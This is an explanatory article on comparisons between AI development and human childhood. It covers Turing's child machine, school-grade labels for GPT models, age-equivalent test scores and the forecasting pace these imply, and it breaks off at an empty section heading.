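# Comparisons between AI development and human childhood and adolescence, and how well they predict capability gains

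## What do people mean when they compare AI to a child or a teenager?

A developmental analogy compares AI systems, their training or their history to the growth of a human child or adolescent. The mathematician Alan Turing drew one in 1950, when only a handful of computers existed. Since chatbots came into wide use, researchers, company heads and newspaper columnists have called AI systems toddlers, schoolchildren, teenagers and graduates. Often they just mean that a system is impressive but makes silly mistakes and needs supervision. Some people also use the analogy to forecast. They reason that if last year's system was like a bright high-school student and this year's is like an undergraduate, a PhD-level system should follow soon. After that, depending on the forecaster, comes a system that is either comparable to a capable adult colleague or well beyond one.

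The value of such a forecast depends partly on what the speaker is comparing to a child. It could be any of at least four things, and people switch between them without noticing.

### Four comparisons under one name

The best-known comparison is the grade scale, which labels successive AI models with school levels, from preschooler to PhD. In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student. Each new model represents the same pupil some years older, and its test results represent the school report, but the scale has no equivalent of lessons.

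Other people compare the training of a single model with a childhood. *Raise a child, not a god* (2025), a column in the Manila Bulletin, dismisses the usual way of training a model as "cramming, not education" and asks for staged syllabi, practice on known weaknesses, and experts who comment on the model's work as a studio teacher would. In this comparison, the model is the child, the training text is what the child reads, the later tuning is correction by a teacher, and the tests before release are exams. Ilya Sutskever makes a similar comparison when he describes a future AI as an eager fifteen-year-old, ready to learn on the job.

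The phrase "technological adolescence" compares humanity, or its technology as a whole, to a teenager, rather than any AI system. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, took up the phrase in a 2026 essay. New technical powers correspond to the strength of a nearly grown body, and laws, institutions and habits of caution correspond to the judgement that comes later. The worry is about the period when humanity has the strength but not yet the judgement.

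Some versions of the comparison also cast people as the AI's parents. In *Why AI today is more toddler than Terminator*, De Kai (2025) writes that "AIs are our children." He means that modern systems learn their behaviour from examples, while older ones followed hand-written rules, so whoever supplies the examples has something like a parent's responsibility. For De Kai, the parents are everybody. In other versions they are the developers, who choose the training material, what to reward and when the system may operate on its own. The Manila Bulletin columnist extends the idea to regulation, likening audits and staged deployment to household rules.

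These four comparisons have different subjects, and mixing them produces claims that nobody has argued for. De Kai's headline uses the word "toddler", but his argument is about how upbringing shapes behaviour, and he doesn't claim that current systems have the abilities of a two-year-old. Aschenbrenner's scale is about test scores, so putting it beside De Kai's headline doesn't show that AI has fallen from a high schooler's level to a toddler's.

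### How a language model comes into being

Knowing roughly how developers make these systems clears up some of the confusion. A large language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a procedure that uses them to predict what comes next in a piece of text. The weights start out random. In pre-training, the first and broadest phase, the training program has the model predict each next word or fragment of a word in very large amounts of text. After each batch, the program adjusts the weights so that the right answers would have been slightly more probable. After trillions of fragments, the model has picked up grammar, many facts, and a good deal of what people write down when they reason.

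Reinforcement learning comes later. The model attempts tasks, such as solving a mathematics problem or repairing software. A scoring procedure rates the attempts, and the training program changes the weights to make highly rated behaviour more likely. Developers usually also train the model on example answers between the two phases, but this section leaves that step out.

After the developer releases the model, its weights normally stay fixed. The model can use what a user tells it within a conversation, and some products save notes and feed them back in later, but neither changes the weights. Lasting learning from experience after initial training is called continual learning, and released models mostly lack it.

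So developers improve AI mainly by replacing one model with another. They train a successor, usually with more computing power, different data and better methods, and eventually retire the old model. They may start from an existing pre-trained model and redo only the later phases of training, or start again from random weights, perhaps with some of the older model's output in the training text.

"Development" can therefore mean one training run, which changes a single set of weights over weeks or months, or a series of products released over years, where much of the progress depends on engineers, budgets and chip factories. A child's growth looks more like the single run, because a sixteen-year-old is the same person they were at six and keeps most of what they had learned by then. The grade scale describes the series, in which GPT-4 was a new model and not GPT-2 with more training.

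### Turing's child machine

Turing distinguished the single run from the series at the outset. Turing (1950) introduced the imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in typed conversation. He guessed that playing the game well would take about a billion binary digits of storage. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working steadily for fifty years might do the job, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". He introduced the comparison with a child because he wanted a quicker, less laborious method.

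Turing reasoned that an adult mind is the product of its initial state, say at birth, its education, and other experience that wouldn't be called education. He suggested that one could program a child's mind and then teach it, instead of programming an adult's. He hoped that a child's brain is like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", so the initial program would be fairly easy to write.

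Turing's scheme fits current practice fairly well, though loosely. The initial state corresponds to the design of the network and its untrained weights. Rewards and punishments, as Turing defined them, are close to reinforcement learning, since they make the behavior that preceded them more or less likely to recur. But he thought they could be only part of the teaching, because the information they give a pupil can't exceed the number of rewards and punishments. His example was a child who has to learn the poem "Casabianca" by guessing and receives a blow for every wrong guess. Turing therefore also wanted an "unemotional" channel through which the teacher could give instructions in some language. Pre-training is not instruction, but it supplies far more information than rewards do. Most of it also looks more like Turing's "other experience" than like education, since most of the text wasn't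 written as a lesson for a machine.

Turing did not expect the first child machine to be any good. The experimenter would teach one machine, see how well it learned, then build another and see whether it was better or worse. Turing compared this process to evolution. The machine's structure corresponds to hereditary material, changes in it to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He hoped the process would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that would fix it. Turing compared childhood to the teaching of a single machine, whereas the grade scale compares it to a series of machines.

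Turing's 1950 paper has only one sentence on how long the teaching would take. He assumed that "the amount of work in the education" would be, as a first approximation, much the same as for a human child. This is an estimate of effort, not years. He also remarked that machine parts worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells, which might suggest a very short schooling, but he treated the extra speed only as a margin of safety, and a human teacher would still talk at human speed. He had taught "a few things" to one simple child machine of his own, but admitted that his method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

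Turing said a little more in a 1951 lecture, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*. He held that education would in practice be essential to getting a reasonably intelligent machine "within a reasonably short space of time", and his only support for this was the human analogy. He imagined a schoolmaster who doesn't know in detail how the machine works and teaches it through a typewriter while it plays chess, Go and perhaps bridge. If something went wrong, a mechanic could return the machine to an earlier state and ask the schoolmaster to repeat the lessons from there. Developers can do this by going back to a saved copy of the weights, but parents can't do it with a child, so even the original analogy contained a difference that matters for speed. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot (2017) quotes Turing's further hope for "a sort of snowball effect", in which everything the machine has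 learned makes the next thing easier to learn. Learning would then speed up, though again he didn't say by how much.

In his 1950 paper, Turing named the end of the century as the time to run the imitation game. In a BBC discussion broadcast in January 1952, he said it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred, according to IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*. He didn't base either date on the length of a childhood, and his idea of a child machine doesn't include a timetable.

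Turing's child machines also differ from present systems whose weights no longer change after release. Gonçalves, who has studied Turing's vision of intelligent machines, describes the child machines as "ever-learning", with an intelligence that grows out of each machine's own experience.

### When an analogy can support a prediction

Philosophers of science have long studied when a likeness between two things justifies a prediction about one of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) explains that if a source and a target are alike in some known respects, and the source has some further feature, then the target plausibly has that feature or a similar one. Here the source is the growing child and the target is AI. The further feature might be that the child has an adult's abilities about eighteen years after birth.

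Counting similarities is not a sound way to judge such an argument. The encyclopedia illustrates this with two relations that obey the same logical rules: "has the same colour as" among swans and "is congruent with" among line segments. Swans of one colour are commonly found together, but it would be absurd to conclude that congruent line segments are too. Similarly, a chatbot resembles a child in many respects (it picks up language from examples, presents made-up things as true, and gets better with practice), but these similarities give no reason to think that it will be ready for university in ten years.

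The list leaves out the connection between the known similarities and the predicted feature. Mary Hesse, whose work in the 1960s still shapes the discussion, required that connection to be causal. Paul Bartha's more recent account, which the encyclopedia also describes, requires a clear link in the source between the shared features and the predicted one. It also requires reason to think that the same kind of link could hold in the target, with no critical difference that would prevent it.

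A comparison is more useful for prediction when the same causes drive both things. Someone who has watched a bowl of bread dough double in size in an hour can predict fairly well how the next bowl will rise, because yeast and warmth drive both, and can adjust the prediction if the second kitchen is colder. Watching the dough doesn't help them predict when a balloon will double in size or how large it will get, even though the balloon is also round and may match the dough's size for a while, because a person's breath inflates the balloon and the strength of the rubber limits its size.

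*A causal approach to analogy*, by the philosopher Wolfgang Pietsch, distinguishes conceptual analogies from predictive ones. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell used a conceptual analogy when he applied mathematical ideas from the theory of heat to electricity, and the test of such an analogy is whether it proves fruitful. A drug trial in mice relies on a predictive analogy, and a mouse's recovery is a reliable guide to a patient's only if the drug causes recovery in both. "AIs are our children" may work well as a conceptual analogy, by getting people to think about what they show a learning system, and still be useless for predicting when a system will be able to do a given job.

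The causal requirement can be too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with laboratory electricity and suggested that lightning too would be attracted by metal points. He knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and the thirteenth, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still treats his argument as plausible because of the correlation. Pietsch also accepts predictions from a correlation, provided that some causal connection, such as a common cause, underlies it. Similarly, if several models in a row have each climbed about one school level per release, users of the grade scale can extend that pattern without claiming that models grow as children do. But the forecast then rests on the models' measured record, and the comparison with a child only supplies names for the levels.

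Without a record of accurate predictions, a comparison is a sound basis for forecasting only if the causes of progress match, and for the school-grade scale they mostly do not. A pupil moves from fourth grade to eighth because their brain matures and the same person gains four more years of schooling and other experience. A new model outperforms its predecessor because its developers spent more on computing, gathered better data or found a better method. Comparing a training run to a childhood has a stronger starting point, since both the model and the child learn patterns from examples and change their behaviour in response to feedback.

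In *A Separate Kind of Intelligence*, the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik takes up Turing's idea of a child machine and gives a reason the comparison might hold. She notes that across a wide range of species, a longer childhood goes with greater adult intelligence and flexibility. Her explanation is that childhood provides a protected period of broad exploration before the demands of goal-directed planning set in. If she is right, and if machine learners face the same tension between exploring and exploiting what they already know, then systems that never have an exploratory phase should turn out less flexible. The correlation across species doesn't prove her explanation, but the prediction about machines could be tested by building systems with and without an exploratory phase.

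### Pace, order, manner of arrival, end point

A developmental analogy can yield four separate predictions about capabilities, and a person can hold one without the others.

The comparison that gets into headlines is about pace. It may mean that AI will reach the next stage in about the time the last one took, or, more literally, that a machine needs roughly as many years or as much experience as a child. The two versions are easy to confuse. A forecaster who expects AI to advance one school level a year is borrowing the school calendar, which children follow partly because schools promote pupils once a year.

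The prediction about order is that AI will gain abilities in the same order as children, with simple conversation and counting well before algebra, and everyday sense before professional expertise. If this were true, a system that lacked an early skill would probably lack the later ones too, and a model that passed a law exam could presumably also do whatever a ten-year-old can. The idea of technological adolescence includes a different prediction about order, that power arrives before the judgement to use it.

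People who compare AI to a child may expect its abilities to arrive gradually or in jumps, depending on how they picture childhood. Some think of it as a series of developmental stages that follow a fixed order, with a learner's abilities organised in one way throughout each stage. They will expect AI to plateau for a while and then reorganise. People who picture a child getting a little taller every month will expect smooth progress. "It is growing up" fits both views, so a forecaster has to say which is meant before anyone can test the claim against the record.

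Children's rapid gains stop when they become adults, so a forecaster who relies on the comparison may expect AI progress to slow near the level of a capable adult. The grade scale encourages this expectation, if only because it ends at the PhD. Turing used the analogy himself, but he thought that once machine thinking had started "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", because the machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other.

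## Can an age or a school grade measure what a model can do?

Anyone who predicts that AI will move from high school to university in a few years first has to show that it's in high school now. People have tried to establish a model's current level in two ways. Some assign it a school grade based on their impressions and its exam results. A few psychologists and computer scientists have given AI systems tests written for children and looked up the age at which the average child gets the same score.

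### Aschenbrenner's labels

Aschenbrenner set out his grade scale in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. The scale covers three OpenAI models released over four years.

Aschenbrenner compares GPT-2, released in 2019, to a preschooler. It could write a few plausible sentences, sometimes a half-coherent paragraph, and answer some very simple questions about a text. One of his examples is a paragraph about the Civil War, the best of ten attempts. He says GPT-2 could barely count to five without getting confused, and its summaries of articles were hardly better than three sentences picked at random from the article.

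GPT-3, from 2020, is the elementary schooler in this comparison. It could write coherently for several paragraphs, correct grammar, do very basic arithmetic, and write simple poems and a little code. It could also do a task after being given an instruction or a few examples.

GPT-4 (2023) is the smart high schooler in this comparison. It wrote and debugged fairly sophisticated code and worked through difficult problems from high-school math competitions. It also outscored the vast majority of high schoolers on the SAT, a college entrance test, and on Advanced Placement exams, which cover college-level material.

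Aschenbrenner changes his standard of evidence partway up this scale. He rates the first two models by what impressed people at the time and the age at which a child would have impressed them by doing the same thing. GPT-4 is the only model he rates by scores that human students also received. The first standard is very loose. GPT-2 was labeled a preschooler, but it was worse than many preschoolers at counting to five and far better than nearly all of them at writing a paragraph about the Civil War.

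Aschenbrenner concedes much of this. He calls comparisons between AI and human intelligence "difficult and flawed" and this one "highly imperfect", but still finds it informative. He also admits that GPT-4 is better than smart high schoolers at some tasks and unable to do others. He thinks most of the gaps exist because the models are "hobbled", meaning that the intelligence is mostly there but something stops the model from applying it. GPT-4 had no long-term memory, could hardly use a computer, and usually answered without working through the problem first. He expected developers to fix such problems fairly easily. As evidence, he cites tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates models, in which versions of GPT-4 carried out many-step tasks on their own. The model succeeded on 5% of the tasks straight after pre-training, 20% in its released form, and nearly 40% with better post-training,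 tools and supporting software.

### High school, college, PhD

OpenAI's leaders used similar labels but put the models in different grades. In June 2024 Mira Murati, then the company's chief technology officer, spoke at Dartmouth's engineering school. She predicted PhD-level intelligence "for specific tasks" in the coming years, according to the school's own report, *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Th'12 Shares Optimism for AI's Future* (Golec, 2024). She also described GPT-3 as "maybe toddler-level" and GPT-4 as more like a smart high schooler, according to Digital Trends. When asked for a date, she said "A year and a half, let's say", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CTO says AI could reach PhD level in certain fields*.

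According to BBC's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'*, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said at the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025 that GPT-3 had felt like talking to a high-school student and GPT-4 like talking to a college student. He said GPT-5 was the first model that felt like talking to "a PhD-level expert" in any topic.

| Model | Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Murati, 2024 | Altman, 2025 |
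|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | preschooler | – | – |
| GPT-3 | elementary schooler | toddler | high-school student |
| GPT-4 | smart high schooler | smart high schooler | college student |
| A later model | PhD or expert | PhD, for specific tasks | PhD-level expert in any topic (GPT-5) |

Three people who had worked at OpenAI rated GPT-3 at levels ranging from toddler to high-school student. They may have disagreed partly because they had different models in mind, since Aschenbrenner specifies the original GPT-3 rather than the much improved GPT-3.5, and the other two don't say which they meant. But the spread of ten years or more, and Altman's use of the word "felt", suggest that none of them was measuring anything.

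Murati's qualification, "for specific tasks", was also gone by Altman's launch. A month earlier, the BBC notes, Elon Musk had called his company's Grok "better than PhD level in everything". In July 2024, a columnist in The Dartmouth (2024), the college's student newspaper, had complained that the moderator never asked Murati what "PhD-level intelligence" meant.

To test its o1 model, OpenAI recruited experts with PhDs to answer GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult questions in biology, chemistry and physics. The model outscored them. In *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which introduced o1, OpenAI wrote that this didn't make the model more capable than a PhD in all respects, only better at some problems that a PhD would be expected to solve. Its scores also varied by subject, from about 93% in physics to 69% in biology and 65% in chemistry with one attempt per question.

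People with PhDs are uneven on these questions too. Aschenbrenner reports that those from other scientific fields barely beat random guessing on GPQA, even with Google and more than half an hour. A model that scores high across all three sciences has therefore done something that almost no individual PhD could do, so "PhD level" on this test describes a panel of specialists. The test also doesn't measure the main thing people do to earn a PhD, which is to complete a piece of original research.

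The mathematician Terence Tao tried o1 on mathematical work and compared the experience to advising "a mediocre, but not completely incompetent, graduate student" (quoted in Willison, 2024). The model could reach a correct solution with a lot of hints, but it didn't come up with the key ideas and made some non-trivial mistakes. Axios' *Sam Altman* (2024) records that Altman retold the remark later that month, leaving out the hints and describing the mediocre student as one "that you could give tasks to".

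OpenAI has also used a five-level scale. TechRadar's *OpenAI has a new scale* describes the second level as a system that matches a person with a PhD at solving basic problems, and the higher levels as systems that act for people, invent things and do the work of whole organisations. NDTV (2026) reports that OpenAI's Greg Brockman spoke of an "AGI era" (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence) at the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, about a year after Altman's PhD comparison.

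### An IQ test for a database

*Measuring an Artificial Intelligence System's Performance on a Verbal IQ Test* (Ohlsson, Sloan and colleagues, 2015) used a proper children's test instead of impressions to assess ConceptNet 4, a database of everyday knowledge contributed by web users. Each entry joins two concepts by a relation, such as "a fawn is a deer". The test was the verbal part of the Wechsler Preschool and Primary Scale of Intelligence, which psychologists mostly use with children aged four to seven.

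That part has five kinds of question. Vocabulary items ask what a common word means, and Information items ask for facts, such as where to find a penguin. In Similarities the child says what two things have in common, and in Word Reasoning the child guesses a word from up to three clues. Comprehension items ask for explanations, such as why people shake hands. The real questions are secret, so the researchers made up these examples. ConceptNet couldn't process the questions as spoken, so the team wrote short programs that reduced each one to a few concepts, queried the database and returned the highest-scoring answer of a suitable type. Ohlsson, a psychologist, marked the answers.

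The publisher's tables convert raw marks into scores relative to children of a given age. Since ConceptNet has no age, the researchers tried several. Scored as a four-year-old, it had a verbal IQ of 100, which is average, so its age equivalent was four. Its IQ was 88 when scored as a five-year-old and 72 as a seven-year-old.

The scores behind that number don't look much like an average four-year-old's. On each part, the average child of that age gets 10, and about two-thirds score between 7 and 13. ConceptNet got 13 on Vocabulary and Similarities, 10 on Information, and 7 on Word Reasoning and Comprehension. An examiner calculates the IQ from three of the five parts and has some choice over which ones to use. The standard three put ConceptNet at the 50th percentile of four-year-olds, its best three at the 79th, and its worst three at the 21st.

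Its mistakes were also odd. Given the clues that an animal has a mane if it's male, lives in Africa and is a big yellowish-brown cat, ConceptNet's five best guesses were dog, farm, creature, home and cat. Ohlsson and colleagues say their result does not show that ConceptNet has the verbal abilities of a four-year-old. They offer the test as a way to compare AI systems and find their weak spots, which seems right.

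A program from the 1960s solved visual analogy puzzles from an IQ test. Depending on the version, it scored from slightly below the median ninth-grader to slightly above the median twelfth-grader. Treating such scores as measures of AI's general ability would imply that AI fell from a high school level in the 1960s to a preschool level by 2015.

### How old is GPT-4?

Unlike ConceptNet, language models are trained on vast amounts of human text, so one could reasonably expect them to have a more human profile of abilities. The best-known attempt to give them an age tested their theory of mind, the ability to keep track of what other people believe, want and feel.

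Psychologists test part of theory of mind with false-belief tasks. In one common kind, "unexpected contents", a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and doesn't look inside. Someone who understands false beliefs will predict that the character expects chocolate. Younger children tend to answer "popcorn", while older ones answer "chocolate". In the other common kind, "unexpected transfer", somebody moves an object while the character is out of the room, and the person taking the test predicts where the character will look for it.

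Michal Kosinski, a researcher at Stanford, gave both kinds of task to 11 language models and compared the results with earlier studies of children. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a research assistant who didn't know his hypothesis wrote forty new tasks, so that the models couldn't have memorised them. GPT-4 solved 75%, a score comparable to that of six-year-olds, according to *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025).

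Kosinski circulated several versions of this study, and the ages changed between them. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) cites a score of 93% for GPT-3.5, about the level of a nine-year-old, and puts GPT-4 at six or seven under stricter controls. *Making sense of transformer success* reports GPT-3.5 at three years old and GPT-4 at seven. *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities* gives scores of 35% for GPT-3.5 and 90% for GPT-4. The same GPT-3.5 model, davinci-003, therefore fell from 93% to 35% between versions, and its assigned age fell from nine to three. Tightening the controls was good practice, but it also shows how much the age depended on the choice of questions.

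In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) changed the stories slightly. In one variation the bag is transparent, so the character can see the popcorn and has no false belief. GPT-3.5 passed the original task but often failed altered ones like this, predicting that the character would hold a false belief. Ullman argues that researchers should start out sceptical about such abilities in models, and that striking failures should count for more than a good average.

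That seems a sound rule for deciding whether a model has an ability, but a failure can have more than one cause. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) altered the transparent-container story in small steps to find out where models go wrong. Their results suggest that models often fail because they don't infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what's in it. The models may therefore lack knowledge about containers and seeing rather than the ability to reason about beliefs. A psychologist can usually assume that a six-year-old has that knowledge. Age norms rely on the same assumption, so the same score may mean something different for a model.

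GPT-4's apparent age differs on other tests. The 2026 *Survey* cites a study in which GPT-4 and two other models beat children aged seven to ten on simple false-belief tasks, though accuracy dropped on questions about what one character thinks another thinks. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* compared models with 1,907 people on a wider set of tests. GPT-4 matched or beat people at identifying false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection, but struggled to spot a faux pas. Based on follow-up experiments, the paper attributes this to extreme caution about committing to a conclusion. Meta's LLaMA2 outscored people on the faux pas test, but apparently because it tended to assume that characters didn't know things, which happened to be the right answer.

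Tests of the same ability have therefore put GPT-4 at six, seven, over ten and adult. Researchers still haven't settled the debate. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) replied to Kosinski that researchers should rule out explanations such as learned associations, as those who study animals and young children do, and build a case from many kinds of evidence. *Understanding Large Language Models* describes later work in which GPT-4 and similar models passed an original task but didn't always pass reworded versions. The ages in the 2025 and 2026 reviews are still those of GPT-4 and its contemporaries, which are now several generations old. A current model might well pass every story in Kosinski's set, including those with transparent bags, and its age would then be above the range the test can measure.

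### Why one number works for a child

An age equivalent is useful for describing a child because children's abilities tend to improve together. Brain growth, schooling and everyday experience improve vocabulary, arithmetic and social understanding over the same years. A child's answers to a few dozen test questions can therefore indicate how the child would do on thousands of others.

Take two invented learners who each sit five tests. The table gives the age at which an average child gets the same score.

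| Test | Learner A | Learner B |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 8 | 16 |
| Arithmetic | 7 | 14 |
| Retelling a story | 8 | 5 |
| Finding the way home | 9 | 3 |
| Noticing that someone is upset | 8 | 2 |
| Average | 8 | 8 |

Learners A and B both have an average age equivalent of eight. Eight is a good guess for A's result on a sixth test, because A's first five results were all within a year of it. B's results were all at least three years above or below eight, so the average, though correctly calculated, doesn't describe how B did on any of the tests.

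The choice of tests also matters far more for B. An examiner who uses only the three best results gets 8.3 for A and 11.7 for B, while one who uses only the three worst gets 7.7 for A and 3.3 for B. Ohlsson and colleagues had a less extreme version of this problem with ConceptNet.

Forecasting depends on how abilities grow. Suppose that B's successor improves to 18 in vocabulary and 17 in arithmetic and stays the same on everything else. Its average rises to nine, a year's growth, just as A's will by next summer, but it is no better at finding the way home. Anyone who expected it to have a nine-year-old's abilities would be wrong about the skills that hadn't improved. Language models have uneven profiles, more like B's than A's, and people call this jaggedness.

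### Where the critics are right

Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, calls the high-schooler label the first "leap of faith" in Aschenbrenner's argument, because the forecast starts from it. He points out that competent high schoolers can drive, do accurate arithmetic with long numbers and handle customer service. If models were already as smart, he says, they would be doing far more of this work. A typical high schooler can't write a grocery list in iambic pentameter, but can almost certainly be trusted not to invent court cases for a legal brief. He argues that putting models and people on one axis hides such differences.

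Some of his evidence is out of date. He cited ARC, a set of abstract puzzles on which the best model scored 43% in July 2024 and people averaged 84%. ARC Prize, which runs the test, has since verified scores above 97% on that version. Anyone who disputes a label by listing things models can't do will have to keep updating the list. But his argument about the common axis doesn't depend on these examples, because a model that no longer has last year's failures can still have a mix of abilities that no person of any age has.

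Another objection is that the labels leave out learning, which is what preschoolers do best. A preschooler learns to use unfamiliar tools, get along with other children and play new games, and partly decides what to learn next. That is how a preschooler can eventually become a researcher. GPT-2 couldn't plan its own learning or find material to learn from. At the top of his scale, Aschenbrenner expects a system that settles into a company like a new employee and works on a problem independently for weeks, which takes a good deal of learning on the job. The scale therefore adds a requirement that it didn't apply to GPT-2, even if he meant to compare only what the model and the child can do at one moment.

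The idea of hobbling also makes the label "smart high schooler" hard to test. Passing an exam counts as evidence that GPT-4 deserves it, but failing at something a high schooler finds easy is attributed to hobbling. Unless someone says in advance which failures count against the label, no result could lower GPT-4's grade.

In fairness to Aschenbrenner, he listed what models lacked and predicted that supplying it would help. One item was that models mostly didn't think before answering. About three months later, OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to work through problems step by step. On the 2024 AIME, a demanding mathematics exam for American high-school students, the average score rose from 12% for the earlier GPT-4o to 74% for o1, according to OpenAI. The claim that models were hobbled was a good forecast of what would improve them, but it's less clear that it justifies the school-grade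 label. OpenAI got this result through large-scale reinforcement learning, which may have brought out an ability the model already had or may have taught it much of that ability. When a student improves this much after intensive training, people normally say that the student has learned something, and they don't conclude that the student's earlier grade should have been higher.

### What the exam results do support

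The best defence of the labels is that they track a large and real improvement on exams. On many exams, GPT-3.5 scored well below the median human test-taker, and GPT-4, a year later, scored near the top. Aschenbrenner reports that GPT-3.5 got a D on the economist Bryan Caplan's midterm. In January 2023 Caplan bet that no AI would get an A on his midterms by 2029, and GPT-4 got one about two months later. On MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, the best models went from about 5% in 2021 to 50% in mid-2022 and over 90% by 2024. Aschenbrenner says that the exams were not in the training data, and cites an outside analysis that found the leading companies' models weren't overfitted to the benchmarks.

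OpenAI also reports that o1 beat GPT-4o in 54 of the 57 subject categories of MMLU, a test of high-school and college-level knowledge. So, at least on written exams, models' abilities tend to rise together, somewhat as a child's do. A model that is a grade above another on this evidence will probably also do better on an exam that neither has taken, and the order preschooler, elementary schooler, high schooler then fairly summarizes which model scores higher.

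Even for exams, school-grade labels are a poor guide to difficulty. A few people also took MATH, a test of high-school problems. A computer science PhD student who didn't especially like mathematics got about 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%. A model that scored 50% was ahead of the PhD student. A score, given with the name of the test and a description of the people who took it, is more informative than the label "high schooler" or "PhD".

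An age or grade label misleads when people use it to infer abilities that the exam didn't test. An employer who hires a seventeen-year-old with excellent SAT scores can assume that the new hire will remember on Tuesday what a colleague explained on Monday. The SAT doesn't need to test this. GPT-4 had equally good scores, but it couldn't recall Monday's conversation on Tuesday unless someone pasted it back in.

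## What pace does the comparison assume, and what pace has been measured?

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner labels AI models by school level and adds in a parenthesis that AI is progressing at "roughly 3x the pace of child development". He says this triple-speed child has just finished high school and will soon be taking the reader's job. A forecast needs a rate like this because a school label describes only a model's current level.

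### Thirteen school years in four

The figure is easy to reproduce if we assume that a preschooler is 4, an elementary schooler 8 and a smart high schooler 17. About four years separate GPT-2 from GPT-4, and the child ages thirteen years in that time, a ratio of about 3.3 to one. The pace also looks steady. OpenAI released GPT-2 in February 2019, GPT-3 in May 2020 and GPT-4 in March 2023, so the child aged four years in 15 months and then nine years in 34 months, or about 3.2 years per calendar year in both periods.

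Other people's labels give different speeds. Murati's labels go from a toddler of 2 to a high schooler of 17 in those 34 months, which is more than five times the normal speed. Altman's go from a high-school student of 16 to a college student of 20, or about 1.4 times the normal speed. The speeds implied by these two leaders of the same company differ by a factor of almost four.

Aschenbrenner offers the child's pace only as a "neat way to think about" the trend. He bases his forecast on extrapolating computing power, so a fairer test is whether each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same number of school years. He estimates that training took about 4 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations for GPT-2, 3 × 10²³ for GPT-3, and between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4.

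| Step | Assumed ages | Increase in training compute | Orders of magnitude | School years per order of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 to GPT-3 | 4 to 8 | 75 times | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 8 to 17 | 27 to 133 times | 1.4 to 2.1 | 4.2 to 6.3 |

On these figures, a tenfold increase corresponded to two to three times as many years of human development between GPT-3 and GPT-4 as between GPT-2 and GPT-3.

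Aschenbrenner could reply that raw compute leaves out better algorithms. He estimates that they added another one to two orders of magnitude between GPT-2 and GPT-4, and he says that GPT-3 was basically a scaled-up GPT-2, so most of that gain came between GPT-3 and GPT-4. If all of it did, effective compute grew by 2.4 to 4.1 orders of magnitude in that step, and each order of magnitude corresponds to 2.2 to 3.7 school years. The low end almost matches the 2.1 school years per order of magnitude between GPT-2 and GPT-3.

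That would make the unit usable if GPT-3's age were known, but elementary school covers both six-year-olds and ten-year-olds. If GPT-3 was 10, the step from GPT-2 yielded 3.2 school years per order of magnitude of compute, and the step to GPT-4 yielded only 1.7 to 2.9. If it was 6, the figures are 1.1 and 2.7 to 4.5. So which step gained more from its compute depends on the age chosen for GPT-3. Because the grade scale has no constant unit, a forecaster can't use it to convert a planned increase in compute into years of schooling.

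The problem gets worse after GPT-4. Aschenbrenner expects three to six more orders of magnitude of effective compute in the four years to the end of 2027, with a best guess of about five, and therefore another jump the size of the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The comparison counts that jump as thirteen years, so another would take the age from 17 to 30. The average eight-year-old easily outscores the average four-year-old on almost any test, but the average thirty-year-old does not outscore the average twenty-year-old by nearly as much. Thirty-year-olds know more about their own work, but that work differs from person to person. A further jump would take the age to 43, which hardly anyone would read as a forecast of greater intelligence.

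Aschenbrenner avoids this by switching from ages to "PhDs or experts". A jump in effective compute has a definite size, and his best guess is a factor of about 100,000. How much that jump increases ability is an empirical question, and age can't be used to measure the increase once the child has grown up.

### Does a capable mind need a long childhood?

Some people draw the opposite conclusion from childhood, that maturity takes years and can't be rushed. Gopnik describes a correlation across species between long childhoods and adult intelligence, which seems to support this view. She adds that brain development follows the same course, with early proliferation and later pruning. If intelligence requires slow growth, a machine as capable as an adult human might need about two decades to develop, and a more capable one longer.

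A common reply to the claim that slow development makes better minds is to compare people with one another. Most highly intelligent adults stood out early, and child prodigies develop much faster than their classmates. Performance at eight predicts performance at forty only imperfectly, so prodigies don't always become the most capable adults. But bright people don't develop later than others, as we would expect if slowness made better minds.

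The two observations are compatible because species can differ for different reasons than individuals do. A human baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis, so much of its brain growth has to happen after birth, and the child then has to eat enough to fuel that growth. Neither constraint applies to AI training. Prodigies have childhoods too, so they don't show that a species could do without one, but they are evidence against the idea that slow development itself produces ability.

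Gopnik's explanation that childhood is for exploring doesn't imply that a machine must take years to develop. A machine may need to explore too, but a program can make an enormous number of attempts in a week. Her explanation does give us a reason to ask what kind of experience a system gets.

### Measuring progress in hours of human work

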